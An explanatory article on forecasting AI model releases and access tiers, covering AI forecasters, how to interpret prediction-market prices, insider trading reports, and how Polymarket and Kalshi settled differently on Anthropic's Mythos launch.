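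| No announcement | 5% | 2% to 15% | 82% to 71% |
| The government intervenes | 17% | 1% to 45% | 83% to 73% |
| A government restriction ends by day 30 | 75% | 37% to 98% | 74% to 82% |
| OpenAI publishes the weights | 1% | 0% to 5% | 80% to 76% |

The chance that a company restriction ends in time moves the answer most, by 20 percentage points. Looking for OpenAI's plans for widening access is therefore a better use of a forecaster's time than studying export law. This ranking could change quickly. If officials asked OpenAI to delay the model, *g* would jump to nearly 100%, and the time they take to approve it would matter most.

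Several inputs can also be wrong in the same direction. If the next model is more dangerous than its predecessors, OpenAI may be more likely to restrict it and slower to open it. With *r* at 55% and *w* at 15%, the probability of general availability falls to 48%. The 79% is therefore much less precise than it looks, and an answer of 70% or 85% would not be obviously wrong.

Except in such extreme cases, the wording of the question can matter more than any of these inputs. On launch day no restriction has had time to end, so *w* and *a* are zero and the probability of general availability drops to about 55%. Confusing "at launch" with "after 30 days" would put the forecast off by 24 points, more than the whole range for any input in the table.

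### AI forecasters

A forecaster can also ask an AI system to make the prediction. In 2026 the best systems became about as accurate as the best human forecasters, at least on tournament questions.

The most direct comparison comes from Metaculus, where bots and professional forecasters answer the same questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, which is statistically indistinguishable from a tie. The gap had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 points in spring 2026. The four best individual forecasters were all human.

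Some tournament questions resemble questions about AI releases. *FutureEval Spring Results* gives the example of whether OpenAI would file to go public before 15 March 2026. Like the tier question, it is about what a company decides by a fixed date, and a forecaster can learn a lot about it from the news.

A second, more disputed comparison comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, which reports that several AI systems are statistically level with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. However, the institute last collected the humans' predictions in 2024 and relies on a statistical adjustment to compare them with newer systems.

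Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that those superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their answers, and that they normally do better in teams. Good Judgment provides superforecasters' predictions to clients, so it has a commercial interest, but the objection is reasonable. *Not So Fast* also says that Metaculus' professionals lead the bots "by a large margin", but the 2026 results no longer support that.

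For anyone who also follows markets, Good Judgment's more important objection is that AI systems may copy prices. Forecasts from an earlier model, GPT-4.5, had a 0.994 correlation with the market prices it was shown. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) tested whether ForecastBench entrants improved on those prices. Of the entrants with enough resolved questions to test, 442 did worse than the price, and none beat it after a correction for the number of tests. The superforecasters' median didn't beat it either. An AI system that has seen the market price therefore can't serve as an independent check on the market.

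Speed is the clearest advantage of AI forecasters. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) estimates that they can do a week of human research in half an hour and base nearly every part of a forecast on historical rates. De Neufville works with Preseen, which makes such a system, but also notes that these systems can't read some web pages and sometimes misapply probability or trust their own reasoning too much. For the tier question, this suggests letting an AI collect launch dates and past restrictions, then checking the dates and whether the five probabilities add up to 100%.

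Agreement between systems is only weak evidence that they are right. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, two systems put the chance that the rate of colds would halve by 2040 at 7% and 8.8%, and a human superforecaster said 5% to 10%, but nobody will know for years whether any of them was right. Success on ordinary tournament questions also may not carry over to strange or long-term ones, according to the essay. A question about access 30 days after a launch is short-term, but past data help least with unprecedented events, such as the government order of June 2026.

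Adding more bots doesn't necessarily help. In Wilson's results, a team of all 274 bots lost to the professionals by 12 points per question, while the ten best nearly tied. A forecaster is better off asking two or three systems with good records, giving them the full resolution criteria but no market prices. It also helps to ask for a separate probability at each step of the tree. If an AI puts general availability at 60% and the tree gives 79%, comparing the steps will show whether the gap comes from different estimates about OpenAI, the government or how long restrictions last.

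## Reading market prices

A forecaster can check a forecast like the 79% above against a market price, as long as they know what the price covers and whether anyone was trading at it. Release markets usually offer several contracts with different deadlines, and the forecaster has to combine them before comparing them with the forecast.

### From deadlines to periods

A contract on release by a certain date covers every day up to that date. Subtracting the price of one deadline from the price of the next gives the chance of a release between them:

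P(release between A and B) = P(release by B) − P(release by A).

On 3 June 2026, ClearMarket's *Will Anthropic release Mythos by 2025?* (2026), a tracker page with the wrong year in its title, copied seven Kalshi contracts on the public release of "a model called Mythos". Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 six days later.

| Released before | Price | Total traded | Implied chance for the latest period |
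|---|---|---|---|
| 1 July 2026 | 21% | $12,000 | 21% |
| 1 August | 68% | $18,000 | 47% |
| 1 September | 80% | $14,000 | 12% |
| 1 October | 83% | $5,200 | 3% |
| 1 November | 94% | $4,900 | 11% |
| 1 December | 87% | $5,000 | −7% |
| 1 January 2027 | 89% | $9,700 | 2% |

The last price implies an 11% chance of no release in 2026. The −7% for November is impossible because release by a later deadline can't be less likely than release by an earlier one.

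As with Manifold's inconsistent prices for OpenAI's open-weight model, a trader could in principle have profited from the mismatch. Yes on January and No on November together cost 95 cents, and the pair was certain to return at least a dollar. But only $211 of the November contract had traded in the previous day, so it may not have been possible to trade at 94%.

The simplest repair is to average the prices that are in the wrong order. The last three prices average 90%, so the curve becomes 83% for October and 90% for every later deadline. Weighting the average by the amount traded also gives 90%. The repaired curve puts the whole 7% for the last three months of the year in October. That timing isn't reliable, so it is safer to merge the three months into one period with a chance of 6% or 7%.

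### Prices that add up to 300%

Some markets have a separate contract for each possible release date. Only one of them can pay, so the prices should add up to 100%. Any excess is called the overround. Bookmakers build one into their odds as a profit margin. On an exchange, a large overround is usually a sign of old prices or wide gaps between what buyers offer and what sellers ask.

Early on 23 June, Polymarket opened a market on the exact release date of GPT-5.6. A mirror site's copy of *GPT-5.6 released on...?* from that day lists 39 outcomes, 31 of them with prices. Those prices add up to about 297%, an overround of 197 points. Traders had put in only $9,826 in total. Sixteen of the dates had $41 each, so one person or program had probably placed the same small bet on all of them.

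If the listed prices had been real offers, a trader could have bought No on all 31 priced outcomes for $28.03 and collected at least $30. But buying No on the 6 July outcome for 74 cents requires somebody else to pay 26 cents for Yes, and apparently nobody would. Polymarket displays the last trade price when the gap between bid and ask is wide, so many of these percentages could each be left over from a single small bet.

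The prices on 23 June weren't all too high by the same proportion, so dividing each by 2.97 to make them total 100% doesn't correct them. Division works when a bookmaker adds a margin, because that raises all the prices by roughly the same proportion. The table compares the divided prices with three of Polymarket's better-traded deadline contracts, from that evening's snapshot on Orrery's *GPT-5.6 released by July 31, 2026?*.

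| Release date | Exact-date market, divided by 2.97 | Deadline contracts |
|---|---|---|
| By 30 June | 14% | 14% |
| 1–17 July | 74% | 66% |
| 18–31 July | 10% | 14% |
| After July | 2% | 6% |

The match for June is probably luck. The last row matters most for forecasting access tiers, because a long restriction would fall there. "Not released before August" was one of the better-traded outcomes in the exact-date market, and its original price of 5% was close to the 6% from the deadline contracts. Dividing by 2.97 cut it to 2% because other prices were wrong.

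The results for single dates are even worse. Sunday 5 July, in the middle of a holiday weekend, gets a higher probability than Thursday 9 July, when OpenAI released the model. Saturday 11 July gets zero because the list had no price for it, although it was listed as the favourite at 31% further down the same page. Orrery's *Will GPT-5.6 be released on July 3, 2026?* had it at 36% that day.

Dividing each price by the total is reasonable when the overround is a few points and all the outcomes have similar trading costs. At 297%, a forecaster should ignore the exact-date market and use the deadline contracts.

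### What the GPT-5.6 traders missed

Polymarket's deadline contracts on GPT-5.6 opened at the end of April, a few days after OpenAI released GPT-5.5. The 1 July figure in the table comes from the exact-date market, which by then had much more trading.

| Date of the price | Released by 30 June | Released by 31 July |
|---|---|---|
| 30 April | 74% | Not available |
| 15 May | 90% | 94% |
| 17 May | 89% | 94% |
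| 22 June | 36% | 94% |
| 23 June | 14% | 94% |
| 1 July | Failed | 93% |

The April price is from Orrery's *GPT-5.6 released by June 30, 2026?* (2026), and the 15 May prices are from a mirror of Polymarket's *GPT-5.6 released by...?* (2026). Codenames for test versions of the model had recently appeared in developer logs, which may explain some of the optimism in May. On 23 June, a new contract for release by 10 July was also trading. Orrery recorded it at 47% that afternoon, after only $2,300 of trading, and it was at 52% by the evening.

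Some of the fall in the 30 June contract needed no news. The price of a deadline contract drops as time passes without a release, and the earlier prices show by how much:

P(release by B, if not released by A) = [P(by B) − P(by A)] / [1 − P(by A)].

On 17 May, Polymarket prices implied a 77% chance of release by 15 June and an 89% chance by 30 June. Once 15 June had passed without a release, those prices implied a chance of (89 − 77)/(100 − 77), or 52%, for 30 June. The missed date therefore accounts for about half of the fall in the 30 June price from 89% to 14%. The same calculation gives 74% for 31 July, but that contract stayed at 94%, so traders must have seen something that made a July release look more likely. These estimates are rough because only $415 had been traded on the 15 June contract.

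*Information Leakage at Population Scale* (Nechepurenko, 2026) found the same drift in other Polymarket contracts. The study scored how far prices had moved towards the right answer just before an event became public. In contracts that resolved Yes, prices had typically moved away from the right answer, giving a negative score. For formal regulatory decisions since 2024, adjusting for the passage of time changed the typical score from −0.21 to −0.02, which is close to no movement. The adjustment made no real difference for regulatory announcements, so the passage of time doesn't explain every fall in price.

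Did traders misjudge how late the model would be, or who would be allowed to use it? OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies on 26 June, four days before the deadline. If it had opened the model to everyone that day, the 30 June contract would have paid. The 90% from May was therefore a good forecast of when the model would be finished and a bad forecast of public access. The two are related by

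P(public by a date) = P(finished by that date) × P(not restricted on that date, if finished).

A trader who was 95% sure that OpenAI would finish in time and paid 90 cents was assuming only about a 5% chance of a restriction. That was too low in hindsight, but the government didn't order Anthropic to cut off foreign users until 12 June, and the public learned of its request to OpenAI only on 25 June. Later launches suggest a 1-in-6 chance of intervention, but even that would have lowered the price only to about 80 cents. The May traders lost mostly because of an unprecedented event.

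Traders had less excuse in the second half of June, and some may have reacted. The 30 June contract fell 22 points between 22 and 23 June, two days before the news of the government's request. Someone could have known about the talks, which had been going on for about a month. Outside testers also knew about the model, and one of them, the head of a software company, said he had been using it "for months", according to Axios' *GPT-5.6 buzz builds with launch imminent* (2026). But traders could also have given up on June because another day had passed without an announcement and only a week remained before the deadline.

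After the limited preview, the same market became much more useful for forecasting access. GPT-5.6 was finished and partners were using it, so nearly all of the 7% on "not released before August" was the chance that the restriction would last through July, which makes it almost a direct price for restricted access 30 days after the announcement. Traders therefore saw about a 93% chance of release by then, compared with the 75% used earlier for a government restriction ending in 30 days, probably because OpenAI had promised general availability within weeks. They were less sure of the exact date. Orrery's *Will GPT-5.6 be released on July 9, 2026?* shows that the correct day was priced at 13% on 1 July, and that this price had swung by as much as 21 points in an hour the weekend before.

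### The market on restoring Fable 5

Within two days of Fable 5's suspension, Polymarket had contracts on when Anthropic would restore it for US customers. The model was already finished, so these prices reflected only expectations about access. A restoration that excluded some users by nationality would also have counted.

| Date of the price | By 22 June | By 1 July | By 31 July | By 31 December |
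|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 June | 56% | 76% | Not available | Not available |
| 15 June | 60% | 79% | Not available | Not available |
| 23 June | Failed | 28% | 68% | 86% |
| 24 June | Failed | 65% | 91% | 96% |

The first row is from a mirror of Polymarket's *Claude Fable 5 restored for US customers by…?* (2026) and the second is from CryptoSlate's *Claude Fable 5 restored for US customers by…?* (2026). The other rows are from Orrery's *Will Claude Fable 5 be restored for US customers by June 30?*, and their 23 June figures are calculated from the one-day changes it lists.

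Traders correctly expected a short suspension from the start, and access returned on 1 July. They were too optimistic about the first ten days and then too pessimistic. The 15 June prices implied that the chance of restoration by 1 July would fall to 47% if access had not returned by 22 June, but by 23 June traders put it at 28%.

The next day the price jumped 37 points, with $134,000 traded. Two days later, the Commerce Department let approved organisations use Mythos 5 again. Traders may have been following public reports about the negotiations, or some may have had better sources. We can't tell from the price alone why they changed their minds.

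Subtracting one contract's price from another's can mislead when one of them has barely traded. On 24 June, release by 30 June was priced at 41% and release by 1 July at 65%, which implies a 24% chance of release on 1 July, the actual release date. But traders had spent only $40 on the 30 June contract, so its price was hardly tested. The 26 June contract was priced at 25% and had $160,000 of trading that day. Using it instead gives a 40% chance of release from 27 June to 1 July, which is less precise but much more trustworthy.

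Orrery's *Will Claude Fable 5 be restored for US customers by July 3?* (2026) was at 99% on 1 July, up 75 points in a day, so it had been at about 24% on the day the government withdrew its controls. The page's price history begins that same afternoon, so what looks like a serious mistake may have been an opening quote in an empty market, not anyone's considered view.

### Spreads, fees and locked-up money

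A market is liquid if people can trade a fair amount without moving the price. Many contracts on AI releases are not liquid. Orrery's *GPT-5.6 released by July 8, 2026?* showed a price of 47% with no trades that day and only $66 of offers to buy or sell. Its *Will GPT-5.6 be released on July 2, 2026?* showed 3%, with a gap of 4.3 cents between the bid and asking prices. If the 3% was the midpoint, a buyer paid about 5 cents and a seller received about 1, so the price was compatible with any probability from about 1% to 5%.

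Some AI markets are far larger. Struct's page on the release of Google's Gemini 3.0 lists 3,568 traders and a volume of $6 million, about 600 times the first-day volume of the GPT-5.6 exact-date market.

Election markets offer some evidence that the difference affects accuracy. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) found that Kalshi's prices were more accurate than every poll-based model the paper tested in the US presidential race, both nationally and by state, and in the Senate races. Kalshi's markets on individual House districts did worse. These markets were as short-lived as many release contracts. They ran for only six days and attracted little money, which gave traders less reason to correct mistakes.

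Trading costs can make pricing errors unprofitable to correct. The pair of Mythos contracts described above would have earned at least 5 cents at the displayed prices. If each contract had a 4-cent gap between bid and ask, a trader would lose 2 cents on each by paying the asking price, and a total fee of 1 cent would wipe out the rest of the 5 cents. Fees vary between exchanges and over time, and Struct shows none for the Gemini market.

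Money tied up in a contract earns no interest unless the exchange pays it. If traders can get 4% a year in a savings account, a dollar that arrives in 190 days is worth about 98 cents today. A trader who thinks Yes has probability *p* will therefore pay at most 0.98*p* for Yes and at most 0.98(1 − *p*) for No. The price of Yes can be anywhere from 0.98*p* to 0.98*p* + 0.02 without giving that trader a reason to buy either one.

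On 24 June, the Fable 5 contract for 31 December had 190 days left and a price of 96%, which is consistent with a probability of about 96% to 98%. That range makes little difference for a likely outcome. But a price of 4% is consistent with a probability of 2% to 4%, so an unlikely outcome could be half as likely as its price implies. Prices for Anthropic publishing its weights, or for a finished model staying closed, are usually around this low.

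### When a price is a probability

Even in a busy market without costs, what the price measures depends on how traders decide the size of their bets.

A market price can be very different from the traders' average belief. Suppose every trader has $100 and bets all of it on whichever side looks cheap. At a price of 60 cents, $100 buys 167 Yes contracts or 250 No contracts. Each Yes must be matched with a No, so the market balances only when 60% of the traders buy Yes. The price then equals the share of traders who think the probability is above 60%. The average belief is 37% if those traders each believe 61% and everyone else believes 0%, but it is 84% if they are certain of Yes and everyone else believes 59%.

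The economist Charles Manski published this argument in 2006. In general, a price of π is compatible with any average belief between π² and 2π − π². The range is narrower when the price is near 0 or 1. The 94% price of GPT-5.6 for 31 July implies an average belief between 88% and 99.6%.

Justin Wolfers and Eric Zitzewitz reached a more reassuring result by assuming that traders are more careful with their money. If a trader with wealth *y* and belief *q* wants to maximise the expected logarithm of that wealth, the number of Yes contracts they should buy at price π is

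*x* = *y*(*q* − π) / [π(1 − π)].

A negative number means buying No. Purchases and sales must cancel out across all traders, which happens only when the price π equals the wealth-weighted average of their beliefs. The price is therefore a sensible summary of opinion, although someone with $100,000 counts a thousand times as much as someone with $100. Real traders presumably include gamblers who bet everything and cautious people who don't, so Manski's range is a worst case.

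The average belief can still be wrong, which only outcomes can reveal. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, compared prices with results for 429,000 contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket. The study fitted the equation

logit(true probability) = *a* + *b* × logit(price),

where logit(*p*) is the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). With *a* near zero, a slope *b* above 1 means that prices are too close to 50%. Political prices were like this at almost every distance from the event. A 70-cent political contract a week before it settled corresponded to a probability of about 83%. Weather prices in the last two days had the opposite fault and were too extreme. Across all Kalshi subjects, the average slope was 0.99 in the final hour and 1.32 more than a month ahead.

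Applying the 1.32 correction to the May price for GPT-5.6 turns 90% into 95%, which would have raised confidence in a forecast that turned out to be wrong. One case doesn't count for much against a study of that size, but Le didn't measure the calibration of technology launches, which on Polymarket fell into a leftover category with celebrity events and memes. There is no good reason to assume that contracts on AI releases have the same bias as contracts on elections, so a forecaster is better off leaving the price uncorrected.

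### Insiders

Hundreds of people may know a launch date before the public does. In early 2026 OpenAI fired an employee for using confidential company information on prediction markets, according to Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI*, which relays a WIRED report. OpenAI didn't name the employee or describe the trades.

The data company Unusual Whales flagged 77 suspicious positions in 60 Polymarket wallets, all on OpenAI events since March 2023, including the launch dates of Sora and GPT-5. Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading* quotes WIRED's explanation that Unusual Whales looked at account age, trading history and bet size, among other things. A newcomer who had read a leak could also meet these criteria, so the 77 positions are not proven cases of insider trading. In the strangest cluster, 13 wallets with no trading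 history appeared in the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its web browser and bet $309,486 on the launch date.

Smaller sums have also attracted attention. The Information reported that four accounts made a combined total of over $13,000 by betting that OpenAI would release a model by 13 December 2025. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December.

In a larger case, Fortune (2026) reports that US prosecutors charged a Google engineer in May with using confidential data to make more than $1.2 million on Polymarket by betting on search trends. The same account reportedly also made over $150,000 betting on the launch window of Gemini 3.0, according to *The Absolute Insider Mess of Prediction Markets* (2026).

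Estimates of suspicious betting across Polymarket are large but uncertain. *From Iran to Taylor Swift* (Mitts and Ofir, 2026) summarises a study that flagged more than 210,000 suspicious bets over two years. Columbia Law School's *Professor Joshua Mitts on Prediction Markets and Informed Trading* reports that these bets won nearly 70% of the time and made $143 million in total. The researchers used profitability as one criterion for flagging bets, so the high win rate partly reflects how the bets were selected. Mitts calls the scope of the problem "open for debate".

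Nechepurenko describes another study, by Gómez-Cram and colleagues, which found that about 3% of Polymarket accounts, some 54,000, are responsible for most of the movement of prices towards the truth. The study identified only 1,950 accounts as possible users of private information, so good public research may matter more than leaks. *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (2026) adds that no statistical method can establish whether a particular trader had inside information.

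The exchanges have become stricter. Polymarket's chief executive, Shayne Coplan, had praised his site's incentive for people to "divulge information to the market". Roberts (2026) reports in *Prediction markets have sparked a golden age of insider trading* that in March 2026 Polymarket banned trading on stolen confidential information, trading on illegal tips, and betting by anyone able to influence the outcome. These rules clearly bar an executive who chooses a model's launch date from betting on it.

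Kalshi also bans insider trading, and in March it began blocking politicians and athletes from certain markets. By August it was checking the employment of traders in selected markets, according to Chepkova (2026, *Polymarket Military Trades May Be Broadcasting Insider Signals to Bots and Whales*). Kalshi's chief executive, Tarek Mansour, argues that transparent trading helps expose insiders (Stephanie, 2026, *Kalshi CEO says prediction markets can catch insider trading*). The CFTC's head of enforcement has said that insider trading law applies to prediction markets.

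Coplan's argument has some merit. If an employee who knows that a launch is tomorrow buys Yes at 30 cents, the price rises and everyone else gets a better forecast. Other traders can amplify the effect. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Prediction market traders mimic potential military insiders, threatening operational security* found that professionals and automated accounts appear to copy the traders most likely to be insiders in military markets.

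But the information tends to reach the market late. Mitts and Ofir describe an account that began betting on a US strike on Iran 71 minutes before the news broke, when the price was still 17%. The browser bets came less than two days before the launch. Bets made that late are almost no help to a forecaster who wants to know in May what will be public in July. Employees of an AI company may also know its plans without knowing what a government will do.

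People who trade with insiders lose money, and they can respond by widening the gap between the prices at which they buy and sell. Suppose Yes and No are equally likely, and 10 of every 100 orders come from insiders who know the answer, while the other 90 come from people who buy and sell at random. If the answer is Yes, there will be on average 55 orders to buy Yes and 45 to sell it, so a trader who sells Yes to anyone who asks has a 55% chance of having to pay out. They have to charge at least 55 cents to break even, and by the same reasoning can pay no more than 45 cents when buying. This is a simple case of a standard model by the economists Lawrence Glosten and Paul Milgrom. The resulting 10-cent gap discourages honest researchers who would otherwise correct the price months ahead.

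For AI releases, where a few people choose the date and most markets are small, the harm probably outweighs the benefit. Even so, a sudden unexplained price jump is weak evidence that a launch is imminent. That evidence should become weaker if the new rules work, because fewer of the people causing such jumps will know anything about the launch.

### How accurate release markets have been

No published study appears to have measured the accuracy of markets on AI releases. The closest is an Open Philanthropy (2023) analysis of Metaculus forecasts on 69 resolved questions, but the questions were about AI progress in general, and Metaculus isn't a market.

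The next table uses the prices in this section for a very small test. It gives the average squared error of four snapshots, counting only contracts whose deadlines had not yet passed.

| Market and date | Contracts | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6, 17 May | 5 | 0.28 |
| GPT-5.6, 23 June | 8 | 0.10 |
| Fable 5, 14 June | 3 | 0.13 |
| Fable 5, 24 June | 8 | 0.06 |

Answering 50% every time would score 0.25, and the May prices for GPT-5.6 did slightly worse. That result depends on which deadlines Polymarket offered. Without the thinly traded 15 June contract, the score would have been 0.20. All 24 contracts also depended on two dates, 1 July and 9 July, and the same dispute with the government affected both.

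A proper study would record prices at a fixed time before each deadline, such as 30 days, and count each launch once, however many contracts it had. It would also separate late launches from models that were finished but restricted, because the GPT-5.6 traders did well on one and badly on the other. There have probably been enough launches since 2023 to detect a large bias, but not a small one.

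## Settling the question

A contract pays according to someone's ruling on what happened, and two exchanges can rule differently on the same launch. This happened when Anthropic released Fable 5 to everyone and Mythos 5 only to approved partners on 9 June 2026. Polymarket's contract on the release of a Mythos model paid out on Yes, while Kalshi's closest equivalent became almost worthless.

### Who decides

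Polymarket leaves most rulings to the UMA Optimistic Oracle, an outside system that accepts a proposed answer unless someone objects. Polymarket describes the steps in its documentation:

1. Anyone can propose an outcome by putting up a bond, typically $750.
2. Anyone else then has two hours to dispute it by putting up the same amount. If nobody does, the proposal stands, and the proposer gets the bond back with a reward.
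3. A dispute starts a second round with a new proposal.
4. If someone disputes that one too, people submit evidence on the chat service Discord for 24 to 48 hours. Holders of UMA's digital token then vote for about 48 hours.

An undisputed ruling takes about two hours, and one that goes to a vote takes four to six days. Proposers who are wrong or too early lose their whole $750 bond. That discourages careless proposals, but the bond is small compared with the roughly $1 million traded on some of the Mythos contracts. The published steps don't stop token holders from voting on a contract they have bet on.

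Polymarket can also clarify a market's rules after trading begins. It publishes these notes on the blockchain under the heading "Additional context", and they must not change the question's basic intent. Traders sometimes see a note as a rule change rather than a clarification. DeFi Rate's *Polymarket Trader Loses $500K After Rules Change on Microstrategy BTC Market* describes a trader who said the exchange had "scammed" him. People had already traded millions of dollars when the rules changed, and the proposed answer of No drew two disputes.

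Kalshi rules on the outcomes of its own markets. According to Kalshi's *Market Outcomes*, the exchange applies the contract's terms to information from the source the contract names, a process that takes from one hour to more than twelve. Under a January 2025 version of its rulebook, Kalshi can refer a case to its Outcome Review Committee, which makes a final decision within 24 hours. DeFi Rate's *How Kalshi and Polymarket Settle Event Contracts (and Disputes)* notes that traders have no independent appeal, and quotes one whose only remedy was to complain on Discord.

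If Kalshi can't determine the outcome, it may pay both sides according to the last traded price. It did this after the February 2026 Super Bowl. People had traded about $57 million on Kalshi and Polymarket over whether the rapper Cardi B would perform at half-time. She danced and mouthed the lyrics without a microphone. The law firm Steptoe reports that Polymarket counted this as a performance. Kalshi's rules excluded dancing without singing, but it wasn't clear whether she had sung, so Kalshi paid 26 cents for each Yes contract and 74 cents for each No.

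Bloomberg Government's *Kalshi, Polymarket Diverge on Handling of Iran War Predictions* (2026) describes the Kalshi payments as essentially refunds, but a trader who had paid 60 cents for Yes would have got only 26 cents back. One Yes trader complained to the CFTC. The agency responded to the dispute by saying that exchanges operate under their own rulebooks, which it does not write.

Kalshi's rulebook also lets it replace a contract's source or change other terms after trading starts if the original source or the underlying event becomes unreliable. DeFi Rate's *Kalshi Codifies Death Settlement Rule in CFTC Filing Amid Iran Market Backlash* reports that the exchange amended the rulebook itself in March 2026, after a dispute over a contract with $21.7 million of trading, so that its settlement rule covers the death of a contract's main subject.

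Metaculus' own staff and moderators resolve its questions. They can also annul a question so that it doesn't affect anyone's score, as they did with the 2026 part of the question on frontier open-source models. On Manifold, the person who wrote the question normally resolves it and may also bet on it. The creator can choose Yes, No or a percentage in between, or cancel the market and return everyone's mana. Moderators sometimes step in when a creator disappears or makes an obvious mistake. It therefore helps forecasters on Manifold to look at how the creator has resolved earlier questions.

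### Why one launch got two answers

The table compares the rules of the two contracts, using Struct's copy of Polymarket's text and ClearMarket's copy of Kalshi's.

| | Polymarket, release by 9 June | Kalshi, public release of Mythos |
|---|---|---|
| Which model | Has "Mythos" in its name, or Anthropic calls it "Mythos-class" or similar, or it is the leaked model | "A model called Mythos" |
| Who must have access | The general public, though an open beta or open waitlist is enough | The public, outside a closed beta, though an expensive subscription is enough |
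| Source | Anthropic, and also credible news reports | None in the rule text |
| Who decides | UMA's process | Kalshi |
| Fable 5 | Counts | Wrong name |
| Mythos 5 | Not public | Not public |

Both exchanges required public access, so Mythos 5 didn't qualify on either because only approved partners could use it. They differed on whether the model had to be called Mythos. Polymarket accepted Fable 5, which was public, because Anthropic described it as Mythos-class. Kalshi required a public model called Mythos, and Anthropic had released none.

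Orrery lists Polymarket's 9 June contract as resolved Yes through UMA by 13 June. The tracker Octagon AI (2026) reports that a Kalshi contract fell from 61% to 1% on the day of the launch. This seems to be the contract for release before 15 June, the only one at 1% the next day. The contract for release before 1 August fell from 92% to 10%.

Contracts with much more time left fell too. The odds of a release before January 2027 were 90% on 8 June, according to Solflare's *When will Anthropic release Mythos*, and 28% on 10 June. Kalshi's traders had been right that Anthropic was about to launch a model of this class, but they learned from the launch that the company planned to sell it under another name. That made a public model called Mythos less likely for the rest of the year.

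Some Yes traders argued that Fable 5 was Mythos in all but name, and accused Kalshi of enforcing its rules arbitrarily to avoid paying. The second charge is weak because traders on an exchange bet against each other, so a dollar that Kalshi doesn't pay to a Yes holder goes to a No holder. The wording also hadn't changed, since ClearMarket had copied the same sentence on 3 June. The traders had a better case that the name was a poor test of what most people wanted to know.

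Octagon AI's summary makes Kalshi's rules look clearer than they were. Octagon states that a "Mythos-class" model with a different name does not count, but the rule only implies this through the phrase "a model called Mythos", so traders had to infer it. Steptoe advises exchanges to test a contract against unusual cases before trading opens. Kalshi could have foreseen this one, because Anthropic had been writing about "Mythos-class models" since April.

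Kalshi's contract also named the wrong company as its source, so taken literally, it required OpenAI to confirm what Anthropic had released. Solflare's copy includes the line "Outcome verified from OpenAI", and ClearMarket's record of the source links to OpenAI's website. Kalshi's template for AI models makes the developer the source, so somebody probably reused a contract about OpenAI and forgot to change the name.

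Solflare's page also bars employees of the source from trading. As worded, that rule covered OpenAI's staff instead of Anthropic's, although a second rule bars anyone with inside information. None of this mattered on 9 June because everyone agreed on what Anthropic had launched, but in a closer case the losing side could have disputed the result.

The difference between the exchanges makes it risky to treat their contracts as the same bet. A trader who bought Yes on Kalshi for 61 cents and No on Polymarket for 35 would have spent 96 cents on a pair that looked certain to return a dollar, and both contracts would have lost. The opposite pair, No on Kalshi and Yes on Polymarket, would have paid two dollars.

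Kalshi's contracts also differed from one another. Octagon AI lists another series, apparently about Claude 5, in which the contracts for September, October and November settled Yes on 9 June. If that series was about Claude 5, Kalshi counted Fable 5 as Claude 5 but not as Mythos.

### When Polymarket's wording changed

Polymarket's original text did not include the clause accepting a "Mythos-class" model. On 13 May, Polymarket Explorer's copy still required a model named "Claude Mythos" or one confirmed to be the leaked model. The wider wording was in use by 9 June. This could look as if Polymarket had rewritten the rules while people were trading.

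The stored copies suggest something less troubling. Polymarket appears to have left the old contracts alone and put the new clause into contracts it added later:

- **Old wording:** The 31 July contract had it on 28 May, in Struct's *Will a Claude Mythos model be released by July 31, 2026* (2026). The 15 June contract had it on 30 May, in Orrery's *Will a Claude Mythos model be released by June 15, 2026* (2026), and still had it on 9 June, hours after the launch, in Struct's *Will a Claude Mythos model be released by June 15, 2026* (2026).
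- **New wording:** The 9 June contract has it, as does the 22 June contract in Struct's *Will a Claude Mythos model be released by June 22, 2026* (2026). A separate market on the exact release date has a similar clause, according to Struct's *Will Claude Mythos be released on June 10* (2026).

Orrery's price history for the 9 June contract begins at midnight Eastern Time that day, so Polymarket may have added the contract just before the launch, when reports already pointed to 9 June. None of the copies contains an "Additional context" note, which Polymarket normally uses to clarify an existing contract.

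This is the most likely explanation, but the copies don't prove it. A tracker can keep showing old text after an exchange changes it. All the copies with the new clause date from after the launch, so the exchange could have added it on launch day. A trader who needs certainty can check Polymarket's blockchain records, where its clarifications appear.

The new clause may not have decided who got paid. The 15 June contract, whose copied rules lacked the clause, rose from 11 cents on 30 May to 99.9 cents on the evening of the launch. Traders evidently expected a Yes ruling even under the old wording, which required somebody to confirm that Fable 5 was the leaked model. That was debatable because Fable 5's underlying model was newer than the one in the leak.

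A forecaster should save the full rules of the particular contract on the day of the forecast. Contracts on the same page can have different rules, so a tracker's copy of one contract's rules is weak evidence about another's.

### Kalshi's later contracts

Kalshi left its original Mythos contracts as they were and listed a second series on Anthropic's whole Mythos tier. According to Hari, the second series' rules exclude the Fable 5 release of 9 June. Adding a series was fairer than widening the original contracts, which would have made people who had bought No on "a model called Mythos" lose money through a change they never agreed to.

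Polymarket's follow-up contract similarly begins by stating that Fable 5 was a Mythos-class model, which leaves less room for argument about which model comes "next". Struct's *Next Mythos-class model released by August 31, 2026* (2026) had copied the contract by 14 June.

The two Kalshi series diverged on 1 September, when Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 launched. In the tier series, the contracts for release before 1 October and 1 November closed early that afternoon and paid Yes. The November contract had stood at 89 cents before the news.

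In the original series, the contract for release before January 2027 traded as high as 39 cents and as low as 13 within an hour. Hari attributes this to buyers who reacted to the headline and sellers who then read the access terms, so some traders had apparently repeated June's mistake. By evening the best bid was 15 cents and the lowest asking price was 24, not far from the last trade of 17 cents in August.

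The first four contracts in the original series, with deadlines from 15 June to 1 September, settled No. Anthropic also restricted Mythos 5.2 when it released the model in November. Under the rules, the contracts for October, November and December should also have settled No.

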